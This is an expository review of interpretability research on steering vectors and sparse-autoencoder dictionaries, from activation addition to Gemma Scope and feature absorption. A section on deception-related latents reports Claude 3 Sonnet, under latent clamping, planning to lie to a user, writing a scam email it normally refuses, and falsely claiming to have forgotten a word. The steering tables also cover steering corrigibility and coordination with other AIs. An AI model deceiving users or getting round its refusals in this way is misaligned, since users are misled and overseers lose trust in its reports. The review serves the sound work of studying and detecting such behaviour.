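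As Cunningham and colleagues strengthened the sparsity penalty, their dictionaries smoothly became sparser and less accurate, and no setting stood out. They took this as some evidence that there is no single correct way to divide activations into sparse parts. Anthropic's team reported on the Transformer Circuits Thread, its online journal, that its dictionaries contained interpretable latents, but it had no clear evidence that these were the "true features" or that the list was complete. It also left open whether features are more than a useful abstraction.

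Bricken and colleagues nonetheless wrote in a summary of their 2023 paper that, for the first time, the next main obstacle to interpreting large models was engineering rather than science. Both studies had used models that were tiny even then, and Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) recall in *Scaling Monosemanticity* that a major concern was whether the method would scale. A dictionary with 100 latents per neuron for one layer of 10,000 neurons would need about 20 billion weights, and Bricken and colleagues thought that training it might take more compute than training the language model itself.

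## 2023–2024: the first steering vectors

Steering vectors take much less work to make than feature dictionaries, which involve learning thousands of directions and then working out what each one stands for. To make a steering vector, researchers usually start with a concept, collect text that expresses it and text that expresses its opposite, and compute one direction from the model's activations on both.

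### The arithmetic of steering

Suppose researchers want a model to sound more cheerful. They write pairs of prompts that differ only in mood, run the model on all of them, and record the activation at one layer, often at the last token. The average over the cheerful prompts is μ₊, the average over the gloomy ones is μ₋, and the steering vector is the difference:

v = μ₊ − μ₋

Whatever the two prompts in a pair have in common, such as topic and grammar, largely cancels in the subtraction. Averaging over many pairs reduces chance differences. While the model generates text, the researchers replace the activation h at that layer with

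h + αv

where α sets the strength, and a negative α pushes towards gloom. The model's weights stay as they were. Clamping a latent changes an activation in a similar way, but along a dictionary direction and by whatever amount brings the latent to its chosen value.

To see why this shifts behaviour, let s be the difference between the model's scores for two possible answers. All the later layers help to determine s, but for a small change in h only its gradient g matters. The gradient is a list of numbers giving how fast s rises as each entry of h rises. To first order,

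s(h + αv) ≈ s(h) + α(v · g)

so steering favours the intended answer whenever the dot product of v and g is positive. The error in this approximation grows roughly with the square of α.

In a layer with only two numbers, if the cheerful prompts average (2, 1) and the gloomy ones (0, 1), then v = (2, 0). If the score difference between a cheerful answer and a gloomy one has the gradient (0.4, −0.1), steering with α = 1 raises that difference by 2 × 0.4 = 0.8. The odds are the exponential of the score difference, so steering multiplies the odds of the cheerful answer by e^0.8, or about 2.2.

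If the score difference is exactly 0.4h₁ − 0.1h₂, the activation (0.5, 3) gives a difference of −0.1 and a 48 percent chance of the cheerful answer. Adding v changes the activation to (2.5, 3), the score difference to 0.7 and the chance to 67 percent. Subtracting v instead lowers the chance to 29 percent.

### Vectors for single sentences

In an early experiment, Subramani, Suresh and Peters (*Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models*, 2022) searched for vectors instead of computing them by subtraction. They used a version of GPT-2 with 117 million weights. For each target sentence, they started from a random vector and adjusted it by gradient descent until adding it made the sentence as likely as possible. They then gave the model only a start token and the vector, and it chose the most likely token at each step.

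When the researchers added the vector at the sixth or seventh of the model's 12 layers, the model reproduced the sentences almost perfectly. Its outputs scored above 99 on BLEU, which measures overlap with the target from 0 to 100, even with the vector added only at the first token. The same procedure scored 34 at the input to the first layer and 7 just before the final output.

A single vector in the middle of a network can therefore strongly control the output, but a vector optimised for one sentence need not represent a concept. Subramani and colleagues came closer to a concept vector in a further test. They averaged the vectors of 100 positive and 100 negative review sentences, then added the difference between the averages to the vectors of other sentences. Adding 1.5 times the difference changed "the desserts were very bland" to "the desserts were very tasty". Subtracting the same amount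 turned praise for a taste into a repetitive string about bitterness, an early sign that strong steering damages fluency.

### Activation addition: one pair of prompts

Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, showed that a single subtraction can be enough to make a steering vector, without running slow gradient descent for every sentence. Their method, activation addition, runs the model on two short prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", padding the shorter one with spaces so that the tokens line up. It subtracts one prompt's activations from the other's at one layer, position by position, multiplies the result by a coefficient, and adds it to the activations at the opening tokens of the user's text.

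Their main test used GPT-2-XL, which has 1.5 billion weights. They subtracted the activations for a space from those for "weddings" and used the difference to steer completions of "I went up to my friend and said". At the best layer, over 90 percent of completions contained a wedding-related word, compared with about 2 percent without steering.

Adding the vector might only do the same thing as adding the word "weddings" to the prompt. Turner and colleagues compared the two on sentences from the web. The vector lowered perplexity on wedding-related sentences by about 12 percent and left it almost unchanged on other sentences. Putting the word in front of each sentence lowered perplexity by 11 percent on wedding-related sentences but raised it by 13 percent on the others. A single word placed before a sentence is a crude prompt, so this is weak evidence about how steering compares with a well-written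 instruction. A more direct check used "Anger" and "Calm". Adding the difference between the two words' initial token vectors at layer 20 had little effect on the text, while adding the difference between their layer-20 activations made the text angry. Most of the useful direction therefore came from the model's computation before layer 20.

Some vectors failed. "Love" minus a space did not soften the continuation of "I hate you because", although "Love" minus "Hate" did. A vector meant to make the model follow every mention of a goose with a special phrase produced garbled text. The successful examples were also chosen favourably, since the researchers tried different pairs until they found ones that worked and printed the most compelling of three completions.

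A 2024 revision of the paper reports broader measurements. Without steering, OPT, a model with 6.7 billion weights, continued 45 percent of negative film reviews in a positive tone. Steering raised this to 56 percent, but it also raised the perplexity of the text, as measured by another model, from 9 to 21, which means that the writing became much less natural. Steering against toxicity lowered an automatic toxicity score from 0.134 to 0.112 and raised perplexity from 9 to 14.

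### Inference-time intervention: steering towards true answers

These experiments changed the topic and tone of the outputs. Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, tried to change whether a model's answers were true. They used TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions designed to draw out common misconceptions, and applied the shift inside the attention parts of the 7-billion-weight version of LLaMA. Each attention part has several heads that work in parallel, and each head adds its own vector to the residual stream.

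Li and colleagues trained a linear probe on every head to tell true answers from false ones. Many probes did no better than guessing, but the best reached 83 percent. They chose the 48 heads with the most accurate probes, out of 1,024, and added

ασθ

to each one's output at every token the model generated. Here θ is the head's truthful direction and σ is the standard deviation of the head's activations along it, so α counts standard deviations. The best setting in their search was 15.

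They compared several choices of θ, each at its own best strength. The score is the share of true answers multiplied by the share of informative ones, so a model can't do well by declining to answer.

| Direction added to LLaMA | Score (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 30.5 |
| Random | 31.2 |
| Probe's own weights | 34.8 |
| Mean of true answers minus mean of false | 42.3 |

Steering along the random direction had almost no effect, so the gain does not come from just any disturbance to the model. More surprisingly, the direction the probe had learned for telling true from false steered the model less effectively than the simple difference of means. A direction that works well for detection can therefore differ from one that works well for steering, much as a latent's encoder and decoder directions can differ.

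The largest gain was in Alpaca, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions, whose score doubled from 32.5 to 65.1 percent. When Alpaca only had to rank ready-made answers, its accuracy rose much less, from 28 to 32 percent. In a comparison on LLaMA where every method learned from the same small set of questions, steering reached 43.5 percent, showing the model examples in its prompt reached 49.5, and combining the two reached 51.4.

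Stronger steering made the model answer "I have no comment" more often, which the benchmark counts as true, so the combined score rose with strength and then fell. With no further tuning, the direction also raised accuracy outside the benchmark, from 47 to 51 percent on a set of real search-engine queries and from 90 to 91 percent on trivia. Based on their results, the experimenters suggested that models may represent how likely something is to be true even while they write falsehoods. Because the model also declined to comment more often, it is hard to tell how much the direction represents truth and how much it represents caution.

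### Representation engineering: reading and control

In *Representation Engineering*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) presented steering as part of a research programme. They argued that researchers should study concepts such as honesty directly in a model's activations, instead of building up from neurons and the connections between them.

The method finds a direction by collecting activations on contrasting prompts, subtracting them in pairs, and applying principal component analysis to the differences. This analysis first subtracts the average difference, which would remove the direction being sought if every difference pointed from dishonest to honest. For behaviours such as honesty, the method therefore reverses the sign of every other difference. Between 5 and 128 examples are typically enough.

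The dot product of this "reading vector" with an activation measures how strongly the concept is present. On TruthfulQA, Zou and colleagues used it to pick the answer whose activations scored highest for truthfulness. Averaged over three sizes of Meta's Llama 2 models, accuracy was 57 to 61 percent depending on the examples used, compared with 32 percent when the models ranked the answers by probability. This method read the models' activations without changing their behaviour. Zou and colleagues also report that making a model more honest raised its score on the benchmark by 18.1 percentage points.

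For control, they list three operations:

- adding or subtracting the vector, as in the cheerful example;
- amplifying what is already there, by adding the vector if its dot product with the activation is positive and subtracting it if negative;
- removing the activation's component along the vector, which turns (0.5, 3) into (0, 3) if v = (2, 0).

A fixed vector shifts the model's activations the same way for every input. Zou and colleagues got stronger results by running each input twice, under two contrasting instructions, and using the difference in activations as a vector for that input alone. The extra runs slow generation, so the team also trained small additions to the weights that imitate the effect.

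### Contrastive activation addition: hundreds of pairs

*Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023) describes the method that most later studies started from. It keeps the fixed vector but estimates it from far more data, using between 290 and 1,000 pairs of prompts for each of seven behaviours. Both prompts in a pair contain the same multiple-choice question, but one ends with the letter of the answer that shows the behaviour and the other with the letter of the opposite answer. The researchers record the activations at that letter, average the differences within each pair across all pairs, and add the result at every token after the user's prompt.

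They tested each vector on 50 new questions. For five of the seven behaviours, the table gives the average probability that the 13-billion-weight chat model assigned to the answer showing the behaviour. Corrigibility means accepting correction or changes from humans, myopia means preferring a smaller reward now, and sycophancy means telling users what they want to hear. The instruction is a short text asking for the behaviour.

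| Behaviour | Vector subtracted | No steering | Vector added | Instruction only | Instruction and vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination with other AIs | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 0.54 |
| Corrigibility | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| Hallucination | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.78 | 0.52 | 0.87 |
| Myopia | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Sycophancy | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.63 |

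For four of the five behaviours, steering could increase or decrease the behaviour, and it added to the effect of an instruction. An instruction alone affected myopia more than steering did, but had no effect on hallucination. Adding the sycophancy vector slightly reduced sycophantic answers, with or without the instruction. In free-form answers from the 7-billion-weight model, sycophancy did increase, but only from 0.6 to 1.3 on a ten-point scale scored by GPT-4.

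Panickssery and colleagues conclude that steering hardly affects general ability. On a broad knowledge test with two options per question, the model gave the correct answer an average probability of 0.63 without steering and between 0.57 and 0.65 with it. But guessing would give 0.5, so subtracting the hallucination vector, which lowered the average to 0.57, removed almost half of the model's margin over chance.

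Making a vector took less than five minutes on one GPU, whereas retraining the model on the same questions took ten minutes on two GPUs. Vectors from the original Llama 2 also steered the chat version, so the chat training had left the relevant directions largely in place.

### Layer, position and strength

Researchers choose the layer by trying many and measuring the effect on held-out examples. They also have to decide which tokens to change.

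| Study | Most effective layer | Tokens changed |
|---|---|---|
| Subramani and colleagues | 6 or 7 of 12 | The first, or all |
| Turner and colleagues (weddings) | 6 of 48 | The opening tokens of the prompt |
| Panickssery and colleagues (smaller model) | 13 of 32 | All after the user's prompt |

Layers near the input mostly represent individual words, so an abstract behaviour may not have a direction there yet. In Llama 2, the activations for opposite behaviours separated into clusters about a third of the way through the layers, often suddenly from one layer to the next. A vector added too late has few layers left to act on it. When Panickssery and colleagues added vectors from layer 13 at other layers, the effect dropped steeply around layer 17, which they suggest is because the model has already used the information by then. A word such as "weddings" needs less processing than a behaviour,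 which may be why its vector worked best at such an early layer.

The right strength also depends on the layer. Activations in the residual stream grow longer with depth, so the same vector changes them proportionally less in later layers. Changing more tokens lowers the strength at which the text starts to degrade. All the groups chose a strength by experiment.

Steering too strongly ruins the text partly because the first-order approximation fails and later layers receive activations unlike any they handled in training. Another cause is that transformers rescale activations to a standard size before each part uses them. For example, the activations (0.5, 3) and (0.5, −3), which come from different texts, point in nearly opposite directions. Adding ten times v = (2, 0) gives (20.5, 3) and (20.5, −3). Rescaled to length one, these are about (0.99, 0.14) and (0.99, −0.14), which are almost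 the same. The later layers still receive the steering vector clearly, but they lose most of what distinguished the two texts. When Turner and colleagues raised the coefficient of a wedding vector to 100, GPT-2-XL kept returning to weddings in broken sentences that no longer continued the prompt.

### How often the effect reversed

Nearly all of these results were averages over many inputs. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) examined inputs individually. They tested the method of Panickssery and colleagues on Llama 2 (7 billion weights) and Qwen 1.5 (14 billion weights), using 40 sets of multiple-choice questions, mostly about opinions, personality traits or attitudes a model might express.

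For every question, they subtracted the score of the other answer from the score of the answer showing the behaviour, at seven steering strengths from −1.5 to 1.5. They fitted a straight line to the seven results and called its slope the steerability. In the worked example, the slope is 0.8. A slope of zero means steering does nothing, and a negative slope means it makes the intended answer less likely.

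Steerability varied widely within every set of questions, and every set contained some questions with a negative slope. In several sets, the vector pushed the model's answers the wrong way on almost half of the questions. Some of these sets had two clusters of questions, one where the vector worked as intended and one where it had the opposite effect.

The first-order formula shows how this can happen, because the gradient varies between questions while the vector stays the same. If another question has the gradient (−0.3, 0.2), adding v = (2, 0) lowers the score difference by 0.6 and cuts the odds of the intended answer almost in half. The average of this drop and the original rise of 0.8 is a gain of 0.1, so a study that reported only the average would show a small improvement.

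Part of the variation came from the format of the questions. Tan and colleagues had randomised whether "A" or "B" stood for the behaviour, so that the vector would not just encode a letter. Even so, the models were easier to steer when the intended answer was a particular letter, or when it was "Yes" instead of "No". Which letter made steering easier varied between sets of questions. These biases explained much of the variation in some sets but left most of it unexplained in others.

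When the researchers repeated the layer search on the sets that steered worst, they almost always found the same best layer, so a poor choice of layer did not explain the weak results. Sets that steered well in Llama also tended to steer well in Qwen, with a rank correlation of 0.77, although the models differ in size, design and training data. This suggests that success depends mostly on the concept and the examples used to capture it.

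Tan and colleagues also changed the prompts after making the vectors, for instance by telling the model to hold the opposite view. Vectors that had worked well before generally still worked, but the effect was weaker on average, especially in Qwen. They carried over better between two prompts when the unsteered model already behaved similarly under both. This is a problem for the main use of steering, which is to produce behaviour that a model would not otherwise show.

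These findings also weaken Turner and colleagues' argument that the success of steering is evidence that a model stores a concept as roughly the same direction across a broad range of inputs. Tan and colleagues point out that success on inputs like those used to make the vector is weaker evidence, because any smooth function is close to linear over a small enough range. A direction that holds everywhere should also work when the prompt changes. Many vectors did so reasonably well, but for the concepts where steering had the opposite effect on half of the inputs, either no such direction exists or the examples failed to find it.

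The study is limited to two models and multiple-choice answers, and a negative slope does not always change which answer the model picks. It concluded that steering vectors are "not a panacea" for controlling models. Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, name it among the studies that dampened the initial enthusiasm. Both that paper and *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) found that how cleanly the two sets of activations separate before steering partly predicts whether a vector will work.

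## 2024: dictionaries for production models

Besides the cost of training, Templeton and colleagues considered whether feature dictionaries might fail on a large model because it works too differently from a small one. In May 2024 they reported results for Claude 3 Sonnet, the medium-sized model Anthropic had released that March.

### Three dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet

The team recorded activations from the residual stream halfway through the model. The residual stream has fewer numbers per token than an MLP layer, so training on it takes less compute, and they expected the middle of the model to hold abstract concepts. They trained three dictionaries on text alone and counted a latent as dead if it stayed at zero over a sample of 10 million tokens.

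| Latents in the dictionary | Dead | Live, approximately |
|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | 1.0 million |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | 12 million |

On average, fewer than 300 latents were active per token. The reconstructions explained at least 65 percent of the variance in the activations.

The autoencoder was nearly the same as in 2023. The main change was that the penalty on each latent's strength now also included the length of its direction, so the directions no longer had to have length one.

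The researchers decided how to allocate compute using scaling laws, formulas fitted to small training runs and extended to larger ones. The compute needed to train a dictionary grows with the number of latents multiplied by the number of training steps. Anthropic had already studied the trade-off between the two on a four-layer model in April 2024. For Sonnet, the lowest loss for a given amount of compute followed an approximate power law, so each tenfold increase in compute cut the loss by about the same percentage. As compute increased, the best number of latents grew somewhat faster than the best number of steps. These laws predict only the training loss. The team had found that low-loss dictionaries tended to be interpretable, but had little confidence that this was the best loss to minimise.

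### Abstract latents

One latent in the largest dictionary fires most strongly on references to the Golden Gate Bridge. Templeton and colleagues had a larger model, Claude 3 Opus, rate the text for about 1,000 of the latent's activations on a scale from 0 (no connection to the bridge) to 3 (a clean fit with the description). Nearly all of the strongest activations were on text that fit the description. Weaker ones included text about other San Francisco landmarks and similar bridges.

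The latent does not depend on the English name. The researchers took the first sentence of Wikipedia's article on the bridge in several languages, including Chinese, Korean, Russian and Greek, and removed any English in brackets. In every language, this latent had the highest average activation in the dictionary. It also responds to photographs of the bridge, although the autoencoder's training data included no activations from images.

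Other latents respond both to instances of a concept and to discussions of it. One fires on code with security vulnerabilities, on prose about them, and on images of people getting past security measures. Another fires on discussions of backdoors, which are hidden ways into a computer system. The images that activate it include hidden cameras and jewellery with a concealed USB drive.

The team tested one latent, which it named the code-error latent, by changing the text step by step. The latent fired on a Python function with "right" misspelled as "rihgt" and on the same typo in the programming languages C and Scheme, so it was not specific to Python. It did not fire on "rihgt" in an English sentence, which ruled out a general typo detector. It also fired on division by zero and on a function call with an invalid argument, neither of which contains a misspelling. These results all fit a latent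 for errors in code, though Templeton and colleagues suspect that the model has many other latents for particular kinds of error.

These latents were chosen as examples, so for a fairer sample the team compared 100 random latents from the smallest dictionary with 100 random neurons. Explanations written by Claude 3 Opus predicted the latents' activity significantly better than the neurons'. For 82 percent of the latents tested, no neuron in any earlier layer had a correlation above 0.3, which the team took to mean that the dictionary had not merely copied neurons. The essay *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* objects that 0.3 is high for chance, since a simulation of random activity produced no correlation above 0.02. Both points can hold if many latents have a real but partial connection to some neuron.

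### Clamping a latent

None of this evidence shows that the model uses the latents. To test that, the researchers changed a latent's strength while the model ran. They made the same kind of edit as Cunningham and colleagues, but to one latent at a time. If the latent has direction d and its strength in an activation h is z, clamping it to a new value z′ leaves the reconstruction error e alone and gives:

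h′ = h + d(z′ − z)

For example, suppose only one latent is active, with d = (0.6, 0.8) and z = 2, and the activation is (1.5, 1.4). The reconstruction is (1.2, 1.6) and the error is (0.3, −0.2). Clamping the latent to 10 adds 8d to the activation, which gives (6.3, 7.8). This is 10d plus the original error.

If the researchers had used the edited reconstruction alone, the later layers would have lost everything in e on every token, which would have changed the model's behaviour even if they had edited no latents. Lamsiyah and colleagues note that keeping e separates the effect of the edit from the effect of losing e, but that the edited activation may still be unlike any the model produces naturally.

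A dictionary direction can be found without choosing the concept in advance, unlike a steering vector made from contrasting prompts. Clamping also adds an amount that depends on the text, from zero where the latent already has the chosen value to a maximum where the latent is inactive, whereas simple steering adds the same vector everywhere. In practice this difference was often small, because Templeton and colleagues usually had to clamp latents well outside their normal range to get interesting results. For example, if the clamped value z′ is ten times the maximum observed value of z, then z′ − z is always between nine and ten times that maximum.

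They suspect such large values were needed because related latents normally fire together and the edit changes only one. At about 100 times the maximum, the model typically produced nonsense, such as one token repeated indefinitely.

Sonnet described itself as the bridge when the Golden Gate Bridge latent was clamped to ten times its maximum. Anthropic briefly let the public talk to Golden Gate Claude, a version with this latent turned up. Clamping the code-error latent to three times its maximum made the model invent an error message for correct code. An edit can also give a latent a negative strength, which the encoder never does, and this pushes the activation in the opposite direction. When the code contained a misspelling, clamping the code-error latent to minus five times its maximum made the model give the output that the correctly spelled code would have produced. When the prompt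 ended with a marker for a new line of code, the same setting made the model rewrite the function with the misspelling corrected, though this result depended heavily on the wording of the prompt.

Another latent fires on functions that add numbers, including functions that only call another function that adds. When the researchers clamped it while Sonnet processed a function that multiplies 1 by 2, the model answered 3 and described the function as returning a sum. This is stronger evidence than a change of topic, because the edit altered one step of a calculation in a predictable way.

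Clamping a latent to zero ablates it, which can show whether the model was relying on it. Sonnet correctly completes "The capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball is" with "Sacramento". The five latents whose ablation most reduced its preference for "Sacramento" over "Albany" represented Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers. When the prompt asked instead for the biggest rival of Bryant's team, ablating the California latent had little effect. Looking only at the most active latents could have missed the California latent, which ranked 97th by activation. The researchers call the example somewhat cherry-picked, and they found no such intermediate steps for some other prompts.

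They also compared clamping with steering vectors in seven cases where clamping had worked, building each vector from the one or two examples that had been enough to find the latent. The vectors worked about as well in two cases and failed in five, including secrecy, sycophancy and code errors. The choice of cases favoured the dictionary, and published steering methods often use hundreds of examples. The test suggests that a finished dictionary can supply a usable direction when examples are scarce.

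### What a latent about deception shows

Some of the latents concerned secrecy, manipulation, seizing power and hiding one's strength until the right moment. Clamping the secrecy latent to five times its maximum made Sonnet plan, in its written reasoning, to lie to the user. Sonnet normally refuses to write scam emails, but it wrote one when a latent for them was clamped to ten times its maximum.

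Templeton and colleagues warn against concluding from this that the model deceives people. They distinguish between knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying. A model trained on many stories of betrayal needs some way to represent it, and clamping can force behaviour that the model was trained to avoid. Activity without clamping is also ambiguous. A latent for dangerous AI became active when people asked Sonnet about itself, but the latent might help produce an explanation that Sonnet's developers trained it to be harmless.

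One experiment came closer to a practical use. When a user asked Sonnet to forget a word, the model replied that it had, although its design makes this impossible. A latent for inner conflict was active just before the answer. Clamping that latent to twice its maximum activation made the model reveal the word and explain that it could not forget it. A latent for honesty had a similar effect. The experiment used a single prompt that reliably produced a false claim, and Templeton and colleagues did not present any of their latents as proven safety tools.

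### Known concepts without a latent

Sonnet can list all the London boroughs and name dozens of streets in many of them, but Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60 percent of the boroughs in their largest dictionary. To search for a concept, they recorded the five most active latents on the last token of a prompt that named it. Sonnet wrote explanations of these latents, and a person judged whether any explanation specifically identified the concept.

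In a similar test on chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, a concept's frequency largely determined whether it had a latent. A dictionary had an even chance of including a concept when the concept's frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of live latents. For the largest dictionary, this was somewhat less than once in 12 million tokens. By the same rule, a dictionary would need about a billion live latents to have an even chance of including a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens.

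A reconstruction can represent a concept that has no dedicated latent. For example, latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" could together identify New York City, but someone searching for a New York City latent would not find one. Templeton and colleagues thought they were probably orders of magnitude short of a complete dictionary. They expected that finding every feature in every layer with current methods would take much more compute than training Sonnet.

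*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* raises a related doubt about whether larger dictionaries keep the latents of smaller ones. The essay's author found counterparts in the largest dictionary's list for only seven of the 22 safety-related latents listed for the smallest. A commenter on the essay replied that the published lists were probably incomplete. Some concepts persisted in finer detail, such as San Francisco, which had one latent in the smallest dictionary, two in the middle-sized one and eleven in the largest.

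### Names that fit only the strongest activations

The essay's main objection is to the labels. Its author estimated from Anthropic's chart that the name "Golden Gate Bridge" fits less than 10 percent of the latent's activations. In the median case, Claude 3 Opus had rated the text as irrelevant to the bridge. The poor fit hardly matters for clamping, which uses very high values, but it matters a great deal for monitoring. An alarm that went off whenever the code-error latent was active would often go off for correct code, and a higher threshold would miss some real errors.

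Templeton and colleagues reply in part that strong activations fit the label well and affect the model most. A participant in the essay's discussion agreed that weak activations matter less individually, but said that removing them still harms the model's predictions. If so, the model uses something the label leaves out. Templeton and colleagues also found that rounding weak activations to zero could make latents more specific without adding much reconstruction error.

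### New rules for choosing active latents

In 2024, several groups built a cut-off of this kind into the autoencoder itself, mainly to prevent the shrinkage that the sparsity penalty had caused in earlier dictionaries.

A ReLU also lets through any small positive value the encoder gives when a feature is absent. Lowering the bias is the only way to remove this value, but that reduces the correct strengths when the feature is present. The table shows different rules applied to the same four latents on two tokens.

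| Rule | First token | Second token |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder values before any rule | 2.0, 0.9, 0.7, 0.1 | 1.5, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 |
| ReLU with the bias lowered by 0.5 | 1.5, 0.4, 0.2, 0 | 1.0, 0, 0, 0 |
| TopK, two latents per token | 2.0, 0.9, 0, 0 | 1.5, 0.3, 0, 0 |
| BatchTopK, two per token on average | 2.0, 0.9, 0.7, 0 | 1.5, 0, 0, 0 |
| JumpReLU with thresholds of 0.5 | 2.0, 0.9, 0.7, 0 | 1.5, 0, 0, 0 |

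*Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) introduced gated autoencoders, which use one calculation to determine whether a latent is active and another to set its strength. The sparsity penalty applies only to the first calculation, so it no longer reduces the strength. On models with up to 7 billion weights, gated dictionaries needed about half as many active latents as ungated ones to reconstruct activations comparably well. A small blind study could not establish whether people found the gated latents easier or harder to interpret.

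TopK removes the penalty. It keeps the k largest values on each token and sets the rest to zero, so researchers can choose the number of active latents directly instead of adjusting a penalty to reach it. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) checked for shrinkage by fixing which latents were active and then searching for better strengths. The search tended to raise the strengths with ReLU dictionaries, but not with TopK. The drawback of TopK is that a simple token gets as many latents as a complicated one. In the table, TopK drops a value of 0.7 on the first token and keeps 0.3 on the second.

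BatchTopK addresses this by keeping the n × k largest values across a batch of n tokens, however they are distributed among the tokens. This makes a token's latents depend on the other tokens in its batch, so after training the autoencoder instead uses a fixed threshold, set to the average of the smallest value kept in each batch. In *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), this method reconstructed activations from Google's Gemma 2 model better than TopK. It preserved the model's predictions better than JumpReLU at only one of the tested settings, k = 16.

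JumpReLU gives every latent its own threshold and sets values below it to zero, leaving the rest as they are. The penalty counts active latents, regardless of how strong they are. The thresholds are hard to train because a tiny change in one usually switches no latent on or off and so leaves the loss unchanged. The average loss over many inputs does change smoothly, so Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, estimate its slope from values close to the threshold. Training raises a threshold if zeroing these borderline values would increase the squared error by less than it would reduce the penalty.

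On Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, JumpReLU reconstructed activations more accurately than gated autoencoders at every level of sparsity, and as well as TopK or slightly better. Random latents from all three scored about equally on interpretability in human and automated ratings. Compared with gated autoencoders, TopK and JumpReLU produced more latents that fire on over a tenth of all tokens, and these tended to be harder to interpret. However, they made up less than 0.06 percent of a dictionary with 131,000 latents.

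### A dictionary for GPT-4

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI used TopK to train a dictionary of 16 million latents on activations taken five-sixths of the way through GPT-4. Only 7 percent of the latents were dead, so the dictionary had more live latents than Anthropic's largest, even though it was half the size. In some of their tests without countermeasures, up to 90 percent of latents had died. They prevented this by starting each encoder row in the same direction as its dictionary vector, and by adding a loss term that trains dead latents to reconstruct what the live ones miss.

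When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations with the dictionary's reconstructions, the model predicted text about as well as one trained with 10 percent of GPT-4's compute. The same dictionary scores 98.2 percent on the loss-recovered measure used in 2023. They think that score is misleading because zeroed activations are too easy a baseline, as Bricken and colleagues had already said.

More latents reduced the error predictably, but larger language models required more latents to reach the same error. The scaling laws also fitted better with a constant term, which represents error that would remain however large the dictionary became. One possible reason is that activations contain noise or structure that a sparse sum of directions cannot capture.

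Low error is not sufficient either, because an autoencoder with unlimited latents could reconstruct activations perfectly by giving nearly every one its own latent, while revealing nothing about how the model organises concepts. Gao and colleagues therefore also tested, mostly on the small model GPT-2, whether single latents could separate the classes in 61 labelled tasks and how widely removing a latent affected the model's next-token predictions. Larger dictionaries generally did better. For GPT-4, however, they reported that many randomly chosen activations were "not yet adequately monosemantic". They also trained on passages of only 64 tokens, which may be too short to show the model's most interesting behaviour.

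### Open dictionaries: Gemma Scope

Researchers outside Anthropic could not inspect Sonnet's activations, and few could afford to train many dictionaries. To make such research possible for others, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) released *Gemma Scope*, a set of JumpReLU dictionaries for Google's open Gemma 2 models. The dictionaries cover every layer of the 2- and 9-billion-weight versions, including the attention and MLP outputs, and selected layers of the 27-billion-weight version. Most were trained on activations from the models before chat training, and some on activations from the 9-billion-weight chat model for comparison.

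In December 2025, Google DeepMind released *Gemma Scope 2* for the newer Gemma 3 family. It covers every layer of all five sizes, from 270 million to 27 billion weights, and its largest dictionaries have about a million latents. In the technical paper, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) describe making a chat version of every dictionary by training it further on activations from the chat models' own responses. They also released transcoders, which approximate what an MLP computes, and crosscoders, whose latents each help rebuild activations at several layers.

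The training rules had changed to address known faults. One penalty keeps the number of active latents near a target, and another discourages latents that fire too often. According to Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, the team also used Matryoshka training to reduce absorption, in which a specialised latent takes over some cases that a more general latent should cover. These releases let outside researchers test whether the latents were the model's own units or partly a product of the training method.

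## 2024–2026: do dictionaries find the model's own units?

A latent can be easy to label without being a unit the model computes with. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) describes three properties that a list of the model's own units would have. The list would be complete. It would also be unique, meaning no different list does the job equally well, and its units would be atomic, meaning they don't break down into smaller ones. Most of the tests researchers ran between 2024 and 2026 bear on one of these properties, and dictionaries had trouble with all three.

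### The latent that missed "short"

Feature splitting was an early reason for doubt. If one dictionary has a single latent for base64 text and a larger one has three, the method doesn't show which number matches the model. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, regard simple splits as tolerable. For example, one Gemma Scope dictionary has a latent that fires on tokens starting with a capital L and another that fires on tokens starting with a small l, and anyone who wants to detect both kinds of token can use the two latents together. The researchers also found a related problem, which they called absorption, that is harder to notice.

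"A is for Absorption" (Chanin et al., 2024) studied spelling because the right answer is known for every token. For each letter, Chanin et al. trained a linear probe on Gemma 2's activations to detect tokens starting with that letter, then looked for the latent whose direction best matched the probe's. One latent in layer 3 seemed to stand for "starts with S". Its F1 score, which combines how often a detector is right when it fires with what share of the true cases it catches, was 0.81 out of 1. But the latent stayed at zero on the token "short", which the probe classified correctly and the model could spell. A latent for the word "short" fired instead.

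Cosine similarity is the dot product of two directions after scaling both to length one. The "short" latent's direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe, about a fifth of the S latent's. But it fired about five times as strongly, so it added roughly as much of the "starts with S" direction to the reconstruction. Ablating it damaged the model's ability to name the first letter of "short" far more than ablating any other latent. When the researchers first removed the probe's direction from the latent, ablating it no longer had a significant effect, so the "short" latent had been supplying the first-letter information in place of the S latent.

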